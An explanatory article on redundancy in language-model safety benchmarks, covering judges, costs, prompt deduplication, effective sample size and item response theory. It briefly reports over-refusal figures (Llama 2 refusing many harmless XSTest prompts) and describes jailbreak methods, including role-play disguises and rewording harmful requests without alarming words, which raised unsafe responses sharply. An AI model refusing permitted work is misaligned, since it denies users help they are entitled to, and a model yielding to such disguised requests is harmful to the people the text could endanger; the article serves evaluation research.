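# Redundancy in large safety-evaluation suites for language models, and how to choose a compact test set

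## What a safety-evaluation suite contains and what it is used to decide

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text, and it can write dangerous things, such as advice on hurting someone, an effective scam email, or encouragement to a person thinking of suicide. Developers train their models to decline requests for such text. To check how well the training worked, they and others send a model a long list of test prompts and count the bad responses. A safety benchmark is such a list together with its scoring rules, and a safety-evaluation suite is several benchmarks run together on one model.

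*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, and a single benchmark can hold tens of thousands of prompts. Running them all takes money and time, and many of the prompts repeat one another or draw a safe response from almost every current model. So people try to shorten suites. Whether a short test can replace a long one depends on what the long one was used for, because a test that ranks models well may not be good at finding failures.

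### From a prompt to a score

The basic unit of a suite is the item, which is a test prompt together with the rule for scoring the response. For example, *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023), a small early benchmark, has 100 prompts, 20 in each of five areas of harm. One prompt asks how to contact a drug dealer. The study gave each prompt to 15 models, once with and once without an added instruction to be careful, and collected 3,000 responses. Three trained annotators labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and the majority label was final. A model's safety score is the share of items on which it responds safely. Without the added instruction, Claude 2.1 gave no unsafe responses and scored 100%, while Dolly v2, an open model, gave 69 and scored 31%.

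The judge is the person or program that labels each response. Human judges are slow, so larger benchmarks use another model as the judge. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that did this, built by MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. Thirteen models each responded to 43,090 items, and LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, flagged 4.8% of the 560,170 responses as unsafe. Three people then checked 1,320 responses, half of them flagged, and found that the classifier was right on 70.4%. They judged 302 of the 660 flagged responses safe and 88 of the 660 unflagged responses unsafe.

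The 88 matter because nearly all of the full set was unflagged. If the classifier missed unsafe responses at that rate throughout, it missed about 71,000 of them while flagging 27,045. This estimate is rough because the checked sample was spread across models and hazards, not drawn in proportion, but the judge's errors could well have been larger than the quantity it was meant to measure. Newer judges also make errors, sometimes in the other direction. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found that language models acting as judges tend to label safe responses unsafe. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) notes that a judge's score is "not a property of the target model alone".

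The formula that turns labels into a score can also produce misleading results. In R-Judge, a benchmark for agent safety, a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models compared.

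Finally, a safety score depends on the set-up in which the model is tested. In SimpleSafetyTests, instructing one model, Wizard-Mega, to be careful reduced its unsafe responses from 50% to 15%. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a change in the opposite direction when the surrounding software used map-reduce, which splits a task into parts and merges the results. Safety scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answering, fell by between 1 and 38 percentage points, depending on the model.

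### The response matrix

The labels for several models form a response matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each item. Each entry is 1 if the response was safe and 0 if it was unsafe. Here is an invented example.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
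| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17% |

All four models pass item 1 and all four fail item 4, so neither item helps to tell the models apart. Items 2 and 5 have identical columns: once you know how these models did on item 2, item 5 adds nothing about their order. (Four models allow only 16 different columns, so two unrelated items can easily match by accident. With a hundred models a match would mean much more.)

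Deleting items 1, 4 and 5 leaves three items, on which the models score 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. The models rank in the same order as before, with half as many items to run. But model A now has a perfect score, and the results no longer show the failure it shares with every other model.

Nearly every method for shortening a suite, including item response theory (a family of statistical models from educational testing), starts from a table like this one.

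### Kinds of item

SimpleSafetyTests consists of direct harmful requests. These requests are the simplest items to write, and a model that fails on them will probably fail on subtler ones too.

Adversarial prompts disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play, to get past the model's training. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then using known attacks. Across the eleven attacks they analysed, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, possibly because they recognised the disguise and refused regardless of the request it contained.

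Some items are harmless requests that look harmful, because without them a model that refuses everything would rank first. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of these, along with 200 harmful counterparts. For example, a model should explain how to kill a Python process (a running program) but not how to kill a person. On the harmless items, a model scores 1 for answering instead of for refusing. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of the harmless items outright and another 21.6% in part.

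Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge to grade free text, because a program can compare the chosen option with the correct one. *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,435 of them in seven categories. Random guessing scores 36.7% and GPT-4 scored about 89%, so the usable range is narrower than 0 to 100%. The bigger concern is that the questions measure whether a model knows what is safe, which differs from whether it acts safely. Zhang and colleagues report that knowing and acting correlate, but *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) cites studies in which models were sensitive to the order of the options or behaved differently when they had to write their own response. Some benchmarks include both formats. *SALAD-Bench* (2024) adds about 4,000 multiple-choice items to its open questions and uses a separate judge for each type.

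The last kind is a task for an agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as web search and email. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks, each in four versions, and uses imitation tools so that nobody is harmed. One task is to find a passport forger online and order a fake passport. For this task, a program checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and emailed the right address, and a language model judges only whether the email really asks for the passport. Agents can earn partial credit, so converting the scores to a table of 0s and 1s requires choosing a cut-off.

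Item counts can overstate variety. AgentHarm's 440 tasks come from 110 ideas. MLCommons built the 43,090 items in its prototype by slotting 725 sentence fragments into 32 templates. Of those items, 27,250 concerned hate, so a plain average over all items would have given that one hazard 63% of the weight. MLCommons avoided this by grading each of the seven hazards separately and taking the worst grade as the overall result.

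### Ranking, estimating and finding

People want three different things from a suite, and they often use the same items for all of them.

Safety-evaluation suites are used to rank models when someone has to choose between them. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a team that must decide which candidate model is safer for its language and sector, and must repeat the test whenever the models change. The useful items for ranking are those on which models differ, because an item that every model passes or every model fails doesn't distinguish between them.

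An estimate of how often a model fails concerns one model and the people who will use it. The size of the number matters, so the items should reflect what users actually send, including the dull requests that every model handles well. Dropping item 1 from the matrix above lowers all four scores, although no model has changed. Most benchmarks don't try to match their items to real use. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their test, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hate prompts. Hate requests were also nearly three times as common in the conversation data, so the estimated exposure was roughly 1 in 90,000 queries for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hate. This estimate is still crude, because a response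 that isn't a refusal can be safe.

Safety evaluation is also used to search for failures nobody knows about yet. Item 4 in the table is useless for ranking models, but it is the most valuable item for this search because it exposes a weakness in every model. The search needs items that are likely to make models fail and that differ from those people have already tried, even if they aren't typical of anything. A fixed list is poorly suited to this. Vidgen and colleagues, in the MLCommons paper, make a similar distinction between directed evaluation, which checks known risks with set prompts, and exploratory evaluation such as red teaming, in which people or programs probe a model for flaws without a fixed script. Most benchmarks are directed. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for known risks with predetermined prompts, 33 look for new examples of risks that people already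 anticipate, and two look for failures that nobody foresaw.

How much published suites affect decisions in practice is an open question. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. The interviewees said the benchmarks were intended for tracking progress, comparing models and holding developers to account. Those working in industry said their own companies based decisions on internal evaluations, built from red teaming, user logs and user feedback. Five interviews is a tiny sample, and customers and regulators can still use public suites when companies rely on internal tests. Still, the interviews are a reason to be cautious about assuming that a better ranking leads to a better decision.

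### What a pass shows

In 2023, Vidgen and colleagues warned that if a model gives no unsafe responses on SimpleSafetyTests, the result "only indicates that no safety risks have been found". The MLCommons paper similarly said in 2024 that its benchmark could identify a lack of safety but could not establish safety. Both warnings were early and concerned modest tests. SimpleSafetyTests had 100 prompts, and the MLCommons benchmark was a prototype that its developers said nobody should use to assess a real system. Bigger suites have followed, so it is fair to ask whether the warning still holds.

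Detecting rare failures takes many prompts. A model that fails on one in a hundred prompts of a given kind has a 37% chance of passing 100 such prompts without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security firm's research lab, calculates that it takes 299 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. If the model fails on one prompt in a thousand, it has a 59% chance of passing them all even with 520 prompts.

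Kaur's main argument, though, is that people have taken the warning too far. She asks how far a clean run of 520 prompts should shift the odds from the hypothesis that a model fails at a given rate towards the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate. When the given rate is 1%, the odds shift by a factor of about 14, which is real evidence. When it is 0.1%, they shift by a factor of 1.3. So a pass can provide considerable evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones, some of which are the catastrophes people most want to rule out.

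These figures assume that the prompts are roughly independent. Five hundred variations on a dozen templates provide far less evidence than 500 independent prompts, so a repetitive suite is weaker than its item count implies, and removing true repeats loses little of this evidence.

A pass also covers only the kinds of prompt in the test, and adding more items of the same kind would not fix this. In the experiment by Maple and colleagues, plain requests about child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons rarely drew unsafe responses, but the same requests drew them more often under attack.

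## What a full run costs

Before cutting a suite, it is worth working out what its length costs. The bill is a product:

cost = items × models × attempts per item × (price of a response + price of judging it)

"Models" counts every version tested, so a developer that tests 50 checkpoints (copies of one model from different stages of training) pays for 50 models. The price in brackets varies far more than the item count, which gets the most attention because it is the easiest number to look up. Fifty agent tasks can cost more to run than 27,000 short chat prompts.

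### The size of the suites

AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 314 categories of risk, has 5,694 items, and SafetyBench has 11,435. RedBench, which pools 37 public datasets of jailbreak (or adversarial) prompts, has 27,870. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) cut RedBench by hand to 15,314 prompts, partly by removing duplicates, but still had 122,512 responses from eight models to sort.

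Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, in *SafetyPrompts* (2025), counted 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, ranging from 40 prompts to 21.5 million. Most are rarely used. For the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024, developers had reported results on only 14 of the datasets, and 13 of the releases had no reported safety results. Nine popular benchmarks drew on 26 datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one benchmark.

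Practice may have changed since 2024. Cost probably doesn't explain much of this neglect, because 42 of the 144 datasets hold 1,000 entries or fewer, and at the prices below, running 1,000 chat prompts through a cheap model and judging the responses costs a dollar or two. Röttger and colleagues call the choice of datasets idiosyncratic and ask for shared standards. They also found that 11 of the 16 releases with safety results relied at least partly on private data, which fits what people in industry told Li and colleagues about their internal evaluations.

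### The price of a response

A large suite can be cheap to run, and the best evidence comes from a paper on shortening suites. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) collected about 370,000 responses by running 29 models on SafetyBench and on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The run took a day and cost roughly $100, or $3.45 per model, so a shorter test could not have saved them much money.

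Multiple-choice items cost the least to run because the responses are short and need no judge. Spagliardi and colleagues used existing results from a public leaderboard for their other four benchmarks, which do need a judge, so they did not have to pay for those runs.

Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, and the much cheaper MiniMax M2.7 at $0.30 and $1.20. At these prices, a 500-token response to a 100-token prompt costs about 1.6 cents from GPT-5.5 and 0.06 cents from MiniMax M2.7.

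Running all of RedBench on 50 checkpoints produces 1,393,500 responses. If a developer's own model costs about as much to run as the market price of MiniMax M2.7, the responses cost about $880 in total. If the model reasons at length before answering and writes ten times as much, they cost about $8,400 at the same price.

The rest of the cost depends on the judge. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives prices for two judges, the small safety classifier LlamaGuard3-8B and the general model GPT-4o. For a stronger judge, the table below uses Claude Opus 4.6 at the prices in *TraceBench*, assuming it reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100 per judgement. The human price comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study that paid crowdworkers $416 to label 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech.

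| Judge | Price per judgement | Whole bill, one attempt per item | Whole bill, five attempts per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | $0.000012 | $900 | $4,500 |
| GPT-4o | $0.0009 | $2,100 | $10,700 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.0075 | $11,300 | $56,600 |
| Crowdworker | $0.083 | $116,500 | $583,000 |

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the final training run for a large model, which Thomson Reuters built on top of an open one, at under $450,000. By comparison, $2,100 is small. Running Opus 4.6 with five attempts costs about an eighth as much as the training run, and five rounds of human labels would cost more than the training run.

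Small models can have many checkpoints to evaluate. EleutherAI, a research group, released 154 for each of its 16 Pythia models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a warning that evaluating checkpoints on this scale can cost more than the original training.

### Judges and people

The cheapest judge in the table, LlamaGuard3-8B, is too inaccurate to be good value. Lin and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 11,100 responses using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.76, while LlamaGuard3-8B scored just below 0. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge every response because a cheap classifier did not work on its data.

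A fairly cheap judge can still be fairly good. Lin and colleagues had copies of a small model argue over each response before one of them gave a verdict, and reached a kappa of 0.73 at less than half the price of GPT-4o. Open models are also now cheap enough to use on long records. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) used three Qwen models to make 211,386 judgements for about $288, with an average input of about 7,500 tokens per judgement. Someone with a large judging bill should therefore try a cheaper judge, and check it against human labels, before deleting any items.

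Another way to save is to use expensive judges only on responses that a small classifier has flagged. Canesse and colleagues ran one such classifier, WildGuard, over their 122,512 responses and kept the 6,380 that it labelled as unsafe and as answering the request. A language model then compared those in pairs to find the most harmful, and people read the top 200 for each of the eight models. Each response went through at least 50 comparisons, which implies at least about 160,000 comparisons in all, still more than the original number of responses.

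Human grading stays expensive because people can't read much faster. The 8.3 cents per TikTok comment covers only about 25 seconds at the study's pay rate, and a long response to a jailbreak prompt takes longer to read. Specialists cost far more, with *Metric Match* (2026) citing rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. If a biologist charged the same rate and spent five minutes on each response, grading 1,000 responses would cost about $42,000. Cutting that test to 100 items would save nearly $38,000 per model. Alternatively, people can label only a sample. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, a person labelled 185 responses to check whether the judge could be trusted with the rest.

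### Repeated attempts

A model may respond safely to a prompt four times and unsafely the fifth time, so a single attempt per item misses some failures. Each extra attempt per item adds the cost of another full run. This is affordable for chat prompts with a cheap judge, as the table shows, but can be too expensive for agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project that runs AI agents on shared benchmarks, spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks with one attempt per task. Hugging Face calculates that eight attempts per task would cost about $320,000.

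The extra attempts help measure how reliably a model succeeds. The same article cites an agent benchmark on which the success rate fell from 60% on one attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Money saved by dropping redundant items may therefore be better spent on repeating the items that remain.

### Agent tasks

An agent works in many steps, and at each step the model usually rereads everything that has happened so far. One task can therefore use thousands of times as many tokens as a chat prompt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL, 2025) calculates costs using September 2025 token prices. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected the results of 242 HAL runs, which cost about $46,000 in total. The median cost of testing one agent on all the benchmarks in that paper was about $800.

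*InferenceBench* (2026) has agents try to speed up the software that runs language models, and its costs depend mostly on which model the agent uses. PaperBench, the most expensive test in the table below, requires an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch.

| Test | One full run | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service tasks | median $22, maximum $180 | Ndzomga |
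| GAIA | 165 general-assistant tasks | median $140, maximum $2,829 | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Verified (HAL's short version) | 50 programming tasks | median $163, maximum $1,600 | Ndzomga |
| InferenceBench | 12 attempts of two hours | about $70 to $1,650 | *InferenceBench* |
| PaperBench | 20 papers | about $9,500 | Hugging Face |

Developers pay these prices repeatedly. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass of SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars and notes that a development cycle can involve dozens of runs. Grading can also be expensive. On PaperBench, an attempt at one paper by an agent running on o1, an older OpenAI model, cost about $400. Grading that attempt cost $66 with a small judge, but would have cost about $830 with o1 as the judge.

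All of these benchmarks measure capability, and prices for agent safety tests are harder to find. At the HAL benchmarks' median prices of $0.18 to $3.26 per task, AgentHarm's 440 malicious tasks would cost roughly $80 to $1,430 per model. The true cost is probably near the bottom of that range or below it, because a model that refuses a task stops after one message. Unsafe models cost more to evaluate on this kind of test because they refuse fewer tasks.

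Tests of dangerous capabilities can be expensive because the agent is supposed to keep trying. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. Bowley's blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* reports from AISI's paper that the best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 used up to 100 million tokens, cost about $80 and took around ten hours. That is cheap per token, presumably because providers give a large discount on text the model has already read. But AISI repeats the attempts, and for several models it ran an average of 15 with up to 10 million tokens each and five with up to 100 million.

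Stopping each attempt sooner saves money. *EarlyEval* does this by predicting whether the agent will succeed, and reports that success rates and rankings on three benchmarks hardly change. This may be fine for a ranking, but it is riskier when the goal is to find the most a model can do, because about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes a task that no model solved with fewer than 30 million. A tester with a limited budget would do better to drop some tasks and run the remaining attempts to the end.

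### Money or time

The largest reductions in length come from suites that were already cheap to run. Spagliardi and colleagues report that adaptive testing can cut the items needed from AIR-Bench by 99.9% while largely preserving the ranking of models. At the prices above, that saves nearly the full cost of a run, which is about $9 per model with MiniMax M2.7 responding and GPT-4o judging, and about $130 with GPT-5.5 responding and Opus 4.6 judging. Ndzomga's method for agent benchmarks removes only 44 to 70% of the tasks, but if cost falls in proportion, it saves between $350 and $560 of the $800 per agent.

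Choosing which items to keep also costs money because it requires full results from a group of calibration models. Public results can make this step free, as they did for most of the benchmarks in Spagliardi and colleagues' study, but a company with a private agent suite would have to pay for its own. If the suite cost $800 per agent and the company ran 20 agents purely to choose the tasks, it would spend $16,000 and need to test another 30 to 45 agents before the savings exceeded that cost. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend their method for expensive tests that are run repeatedly, and suggest running the full benchmark for one-off evaluations.

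Time is often a better reason than money to shorten a chat suite. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single rate-limited connection. At 60 requests a minute, one pass through RedBench takes nearly eight hours, and five attempts per item take 39 hours, more than half of a three-day window. A 300-item test with five attempts per item takes 25 minutes, leaving the rest of the window for agent tasks or for finding failures that no existing suite covers.

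## Finding prompts that repeat one another

The safest items to cut from a suite are usually those that repeat other items. Finding them takes only the text of the prompts, without paying for model responses. The usual procedure is to score every pair of prompts for similarity, treat pairs above some threshold as repeats, group the repeats, and keep one prompt from each group.

### Measuring similarity

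The simplest measure compares characters. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how much dangerous help a model gives, puts each prompt into lower case, removes the spaces and cuts the text into overlapping eight-character pieces. The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of distinct pieces across both. "How do I pick a lock" has eight pieces. "How do I pick a lock quickly" has the same eight and seven more, so the similarity is 8/15, or 0.53. "What opens a lock when the key is lost" shares no pieces with either prompt and scores 0, although its meaning is much the same.

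Catching paraphrases takes an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Developers train these models so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two prompts with lists a and b,

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

Embeddings still miss some repeats. Apart from *FUSE*, most work on this problem comes from general benchmarks. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), which describes how to generate exam questions, uses a much wider definition of a duplicate. Two questions are duplicates if the same reasoning solves both, even when the wording, numbers and scenario differ. The generating model must apply this definition itself, and a cosine threshold of 0.90 is only a second check.

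Grouping is less straightforward than it sounds. Suppose A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C fall below the threshold. Putting all linked prompts in one group keeps one of the three. The second check in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation* instead goes down the list and discards any question too similar to one it has already kept. If A comes first, A and C both survive. If B comes first, only B does. The order of the file can therefore change the length of the test. (Some methods go further and choose the whole short test from text similarity, as *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) does with a graph of similar prompts.)

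### Choosing the threshold

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, looked for repeats in AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests that many later benchmarks borrow from. They measured the cosine similarity between prompts and tried several thresholds for counting a prompt as a repeat. For AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, the number of repeats depends almost entirely on the threshold.

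| Threshold | AdvBench prompts with at least one near-duplicate |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | over 11% |
| 0.95 | over 45% |
| 0.85 | about 89% |

Nobody has established a correct threshold, so Golchin and Wetter used GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, as a baseline. They drew random samples of the same size as each safety set, because a larger set contains more pairs that could match (134,940 for 520 prompts, but only 19,900 for 200). At a threshold of 0.85, about 6% of the 520 mathematics problems had a near-duplicate. HarmBench was much less repetitive than AdvBench. At the same threshold, 16% of its 200 prompts had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% of a mathematics sample of that size.

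This is good evidence that AdvBench is unusually repetitive, but it doesn't establish which similarity threshold to use. Many requests in safety sets begin with the same words, which raises the similarity between requests for quite different things. Golchin and Wetter chose their embedding model partly to limit this effect. For their experiments they used a threshold of 0.9, which left 207 AdvBench prompts and all 200 from HarmBench. Many of the AdvBench prompts flagged as duplicates at 0.85 are probably separate requests.

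The percentages in the table are also higher than the share of prompts one can delete. In a group of four near-duplicates, all four count as duplicated, but one can delete only three. If 45% of AdvBench consisted of pairs of near-duplicates, deleting one prompt from each pair would shorten it by about 23%.

A threshold doesn't carry over from one embedding model to another either. In *SafetyFlow*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a newer embedding model and lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 because 0.9 left too many repeats. Anyone shortening a suite should read a few dozen pairs of prompts just above and just below the proposed threshold, and again after changing the embedding model.

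### Effective sample size

Repeated prompts make a result look more certain than it is. Jin and colleagues tested 12 models on 200 open-ended queries about chemistry and biology. At a Jaccard threshold of 0.80, 38 of the queries were repeats, which left 162 distinct ones. No two queries were identical. All the repeats came from a set of 66 questions about laboratory protocols, which fell into 28 groups, the largest with 12 members.

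The margin of error on a percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of independent prompts. The effective sample size is the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise result. If the 200 queries have an effective sample size of 162, the margin should be √(200/162) = 1.11 times as wide as it would be if all 200 were independent. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 refused or returned an empty response on 23% of the queries. The 95% margin on that figure is ±5.8 points with 200 independent prompts and ±6.5 points with 162.

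This correction is right for someone who deletes the 38 repeats. Someone who keeps all 200 responses and takes a plain average may need a larger one, because the group of 12 then counts twelve times. In the extreme case, where the prompts in a group always draw the same response, the effective sample size is

n² / (m₁² + m₂² + …)

where n is the number of prompts and each m is the size of a group, with an unrepeated prompt counting as a group of one. For the groups in *FUSE* this comes to 40,000 / 486, or about 82, and the margin should be 1.56 times as wide. Responses within a group probably don't always agree, so the real number is higher than 82. But unless they agree only weakly (a correlation below about 0.16), deleting the repeats gives a more precise estimate than keeping them.

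Repeated prompts do not always change how models rank. Jin and colleagues ranked 12 models by expected harm, which combines how often a model complies and how harmful its responses are. Correcting for repeats hardly changed the order, with a rank agreement of 0.99.

Other benchmarks also contain clusters of similar prompts. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, checked 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks with the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for tight clusters. All 15 scored above 0.6. The three parts of HarmBench scored between 0.61 and 0.66, and GSM8K scored 0.71. GSM8K can score higher than HarmBench despite having fewer near-duplicates because prompts can gather loosely around topics without any two being nearly the same. Loose clusters are a weaker reason to delete prompts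 than near-duplicates are.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested how much clustering affects results by running two small, older models on four sets of attacks from Garak, an open-source tool for probing models. They grouped similar prompts, assumed a single success rate within each group and gave each group equal weight. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, so at the upper end 100 prompts were equivalent to about 18 independent ones.

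On one of these sets, designed to make a model output terminal control codes, the attacks had an average success rate of 31% against Mamba-2.8B and 21% against Pythia-2.8B when every prompt counted equally. When each group counted equally instead, the rates were 26% and 24%. Using groups from human labels rather than embeddings reversed the order, with rates of 20% and 23%. The human labels fitted this set slightly worse than the embeddings did, so the reversal is not a firm result. Still, the original ten-point gap came largely from how often the benchmark repeated certain prompts. It helps to check whether a few large groups dominate the score before trusting a ranking.

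### Filtering two million prompts

*SafetyFlow* used the same tools to build a benchmark. Zhu and colleagues collected about two million harmful texts from websites, existing benchmarks and language models, then had AI agents sort, reword, translate and filter them. After removing repeats, the agents tested the remaining prompts on a random set of models and discarded those that never drew an unsafe response. This step was meant to remove harmless prompts and easy ones, such as a bare request for bomb-making instructions. The finished benchmark has 23,446 prompts.

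Zhu and colleagues then left out each step in turn and measured the gap in safety scores between the safest and least safe models.

| Version | Prompts | Gap in safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Finished benchmark | 23,446 | 33.4 points |
| Without removing repeats | 46,534 | 27.6 points |
| Without removing harmless and easy prompts | 69,436 | 12.7 points |

Removing repeats halved the length of the test and slightly widened the gap between models. Most of the separation came from the other filter, which uses the models' responses. That filter also makes every model look worse, so the scores don't estimate how often a model fails in use.

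Zhu and colleagues also tested how far the benchmark could shrink before its scores became unstable. Using four open models, they put the limit at about 22,500 prompts. This is weak evidence against short tests, because they kept the hardest prompts first. Each smaller set was therefore also harder, which would have changed the scores by itself. Random error is too small to explain such a high limit. The average unsafe rate on the finished benchmark was 17%, and with 1,000 independent prompts the margin of error would be about ±2.3 points, which is small compared with a gap of 33 points. A better test would remove prompts at random or keep the mix of difficulty constant.

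### Repeats across benchmarks

A suite can contain repeated prompts even if none of its individual benchmarks does, because some benchmarks reuse prompts from others. For example, 25 of the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, come directly from AdvBench. Zhu and colleagues removed similar prompts across four existing benchmarks and found that about 30% of each was redundant, and 40% of AIR-Bench.

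One safety benchmark is not a reliable substitute for another. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, embedded the prompts of five benchmarks, reduced the embeddings to a two-dimensional map and divided the map into six clusters, each roughly matching a type of harm. The benchmarks emphasized different harms, with GretelAI concentrating on privacy, for example, and WildGuardMix on self-harm.

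The clusters had a silhouette score of 0.470, a moderate separation on a scale from −1 to 1. The score is higher when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster. It measures how well the types of harm separate, and all five benchmarks could contain all six types in different proportions, so the result doesn't support a word as strong as "orthogonality". Prompt length may account for some of the pattern, since the typical prompt in GretelAI and WildGuardMix has over 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three. Reducing embeddings to two dimensions can also distort the distances between them.

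Even with these weaknesses, the finding is compatible with heavy repetition. A benchmark can contain 50 nearly identical prompts about privacy and still be the only one in the suite that covers privacy. It is therefore safer to remove repeats within each type of harm than to drop a whole benchmark just because many of its prompts have matches elsewhere.

### When similar wording is not repetition

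XSTest depends on prompts with similar wording, such as its questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. A filter that merged the two would remove the contrast the benchmark was written to test.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, built a small question set, RedundantQA, to study this problem. Each question comes with two paraphrases, which test the same knowledge, and two look-alikes, which share most of its words but have different answers. To tell paraphrases from look-alikes, Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared a model's predictions on each pair of questions instead of comparing their wording. This method requires the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, which developers of commercial models often don't provide.

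Another option is to compare results across many models. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated both the text similarity of two items and the correlation between their columns in the response matrix, and discarded an item if either was too high. That may be reasonable for reproducing average scores on general benchmarks, which was their aim. It is risky for a safety suite because it deletes similar-looking prompts that draw different responses. Requiring both measures to be high would be more cautious. The two can differ a good deal. Across 89 general benchmarks, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, found only moderate overlap in the meaning of the questions but uniformly high correlations between the results.

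Rewording a request can also turn a safe response into an unsafe one. Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite the 207 distinct AdvBench requests without their alarming words while trying to preserve the intent and details. Across ten models, the average share of unsafe responses rose from 3.9% to 87.5%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the rewriting often changed a request's setting as well as its vocabulary, and because GPT-5.1 also judged the responses. But a rise that large is hard to attribute to the judge alone. A test set with only the original wordings would have missed nearly all of these failures.

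Suites of adversarial prompts need particular care when they are filtered by text similarity. If 50 different requests sit inside the same long role-play script, most of their text is identical and the filter may delete 49 of them. The filter may also keep all 50 versions of a single request if each uses a different script. It is better to label each item with its underlying request and its method of attack, and to delete an item only when another one matches it on both.

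## Fitting a response model and reading redundancy from it

Comparing the text of prompts finds items that repeat one another, but it misses items that are redundant because models all respond to them in the same way. A request for help stalking someone and a request for a pipe bomb recipe share little text, but if nearly every model refuses both, neither helps to show which model is safer. Finding such items requires analysing the response matrix, and the standard tool for this is item response theory (IRT), which examiners also use for human tests such as the GRE.

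### The two-parameter model

IRT places language models and test items on the same scale. Each language model has an ability, θ (theta), which here means how safely it tends to respond. Each item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The usual version for safety suites, the two-parameter logistic model or 2PL, gives the probability of a safe response as

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

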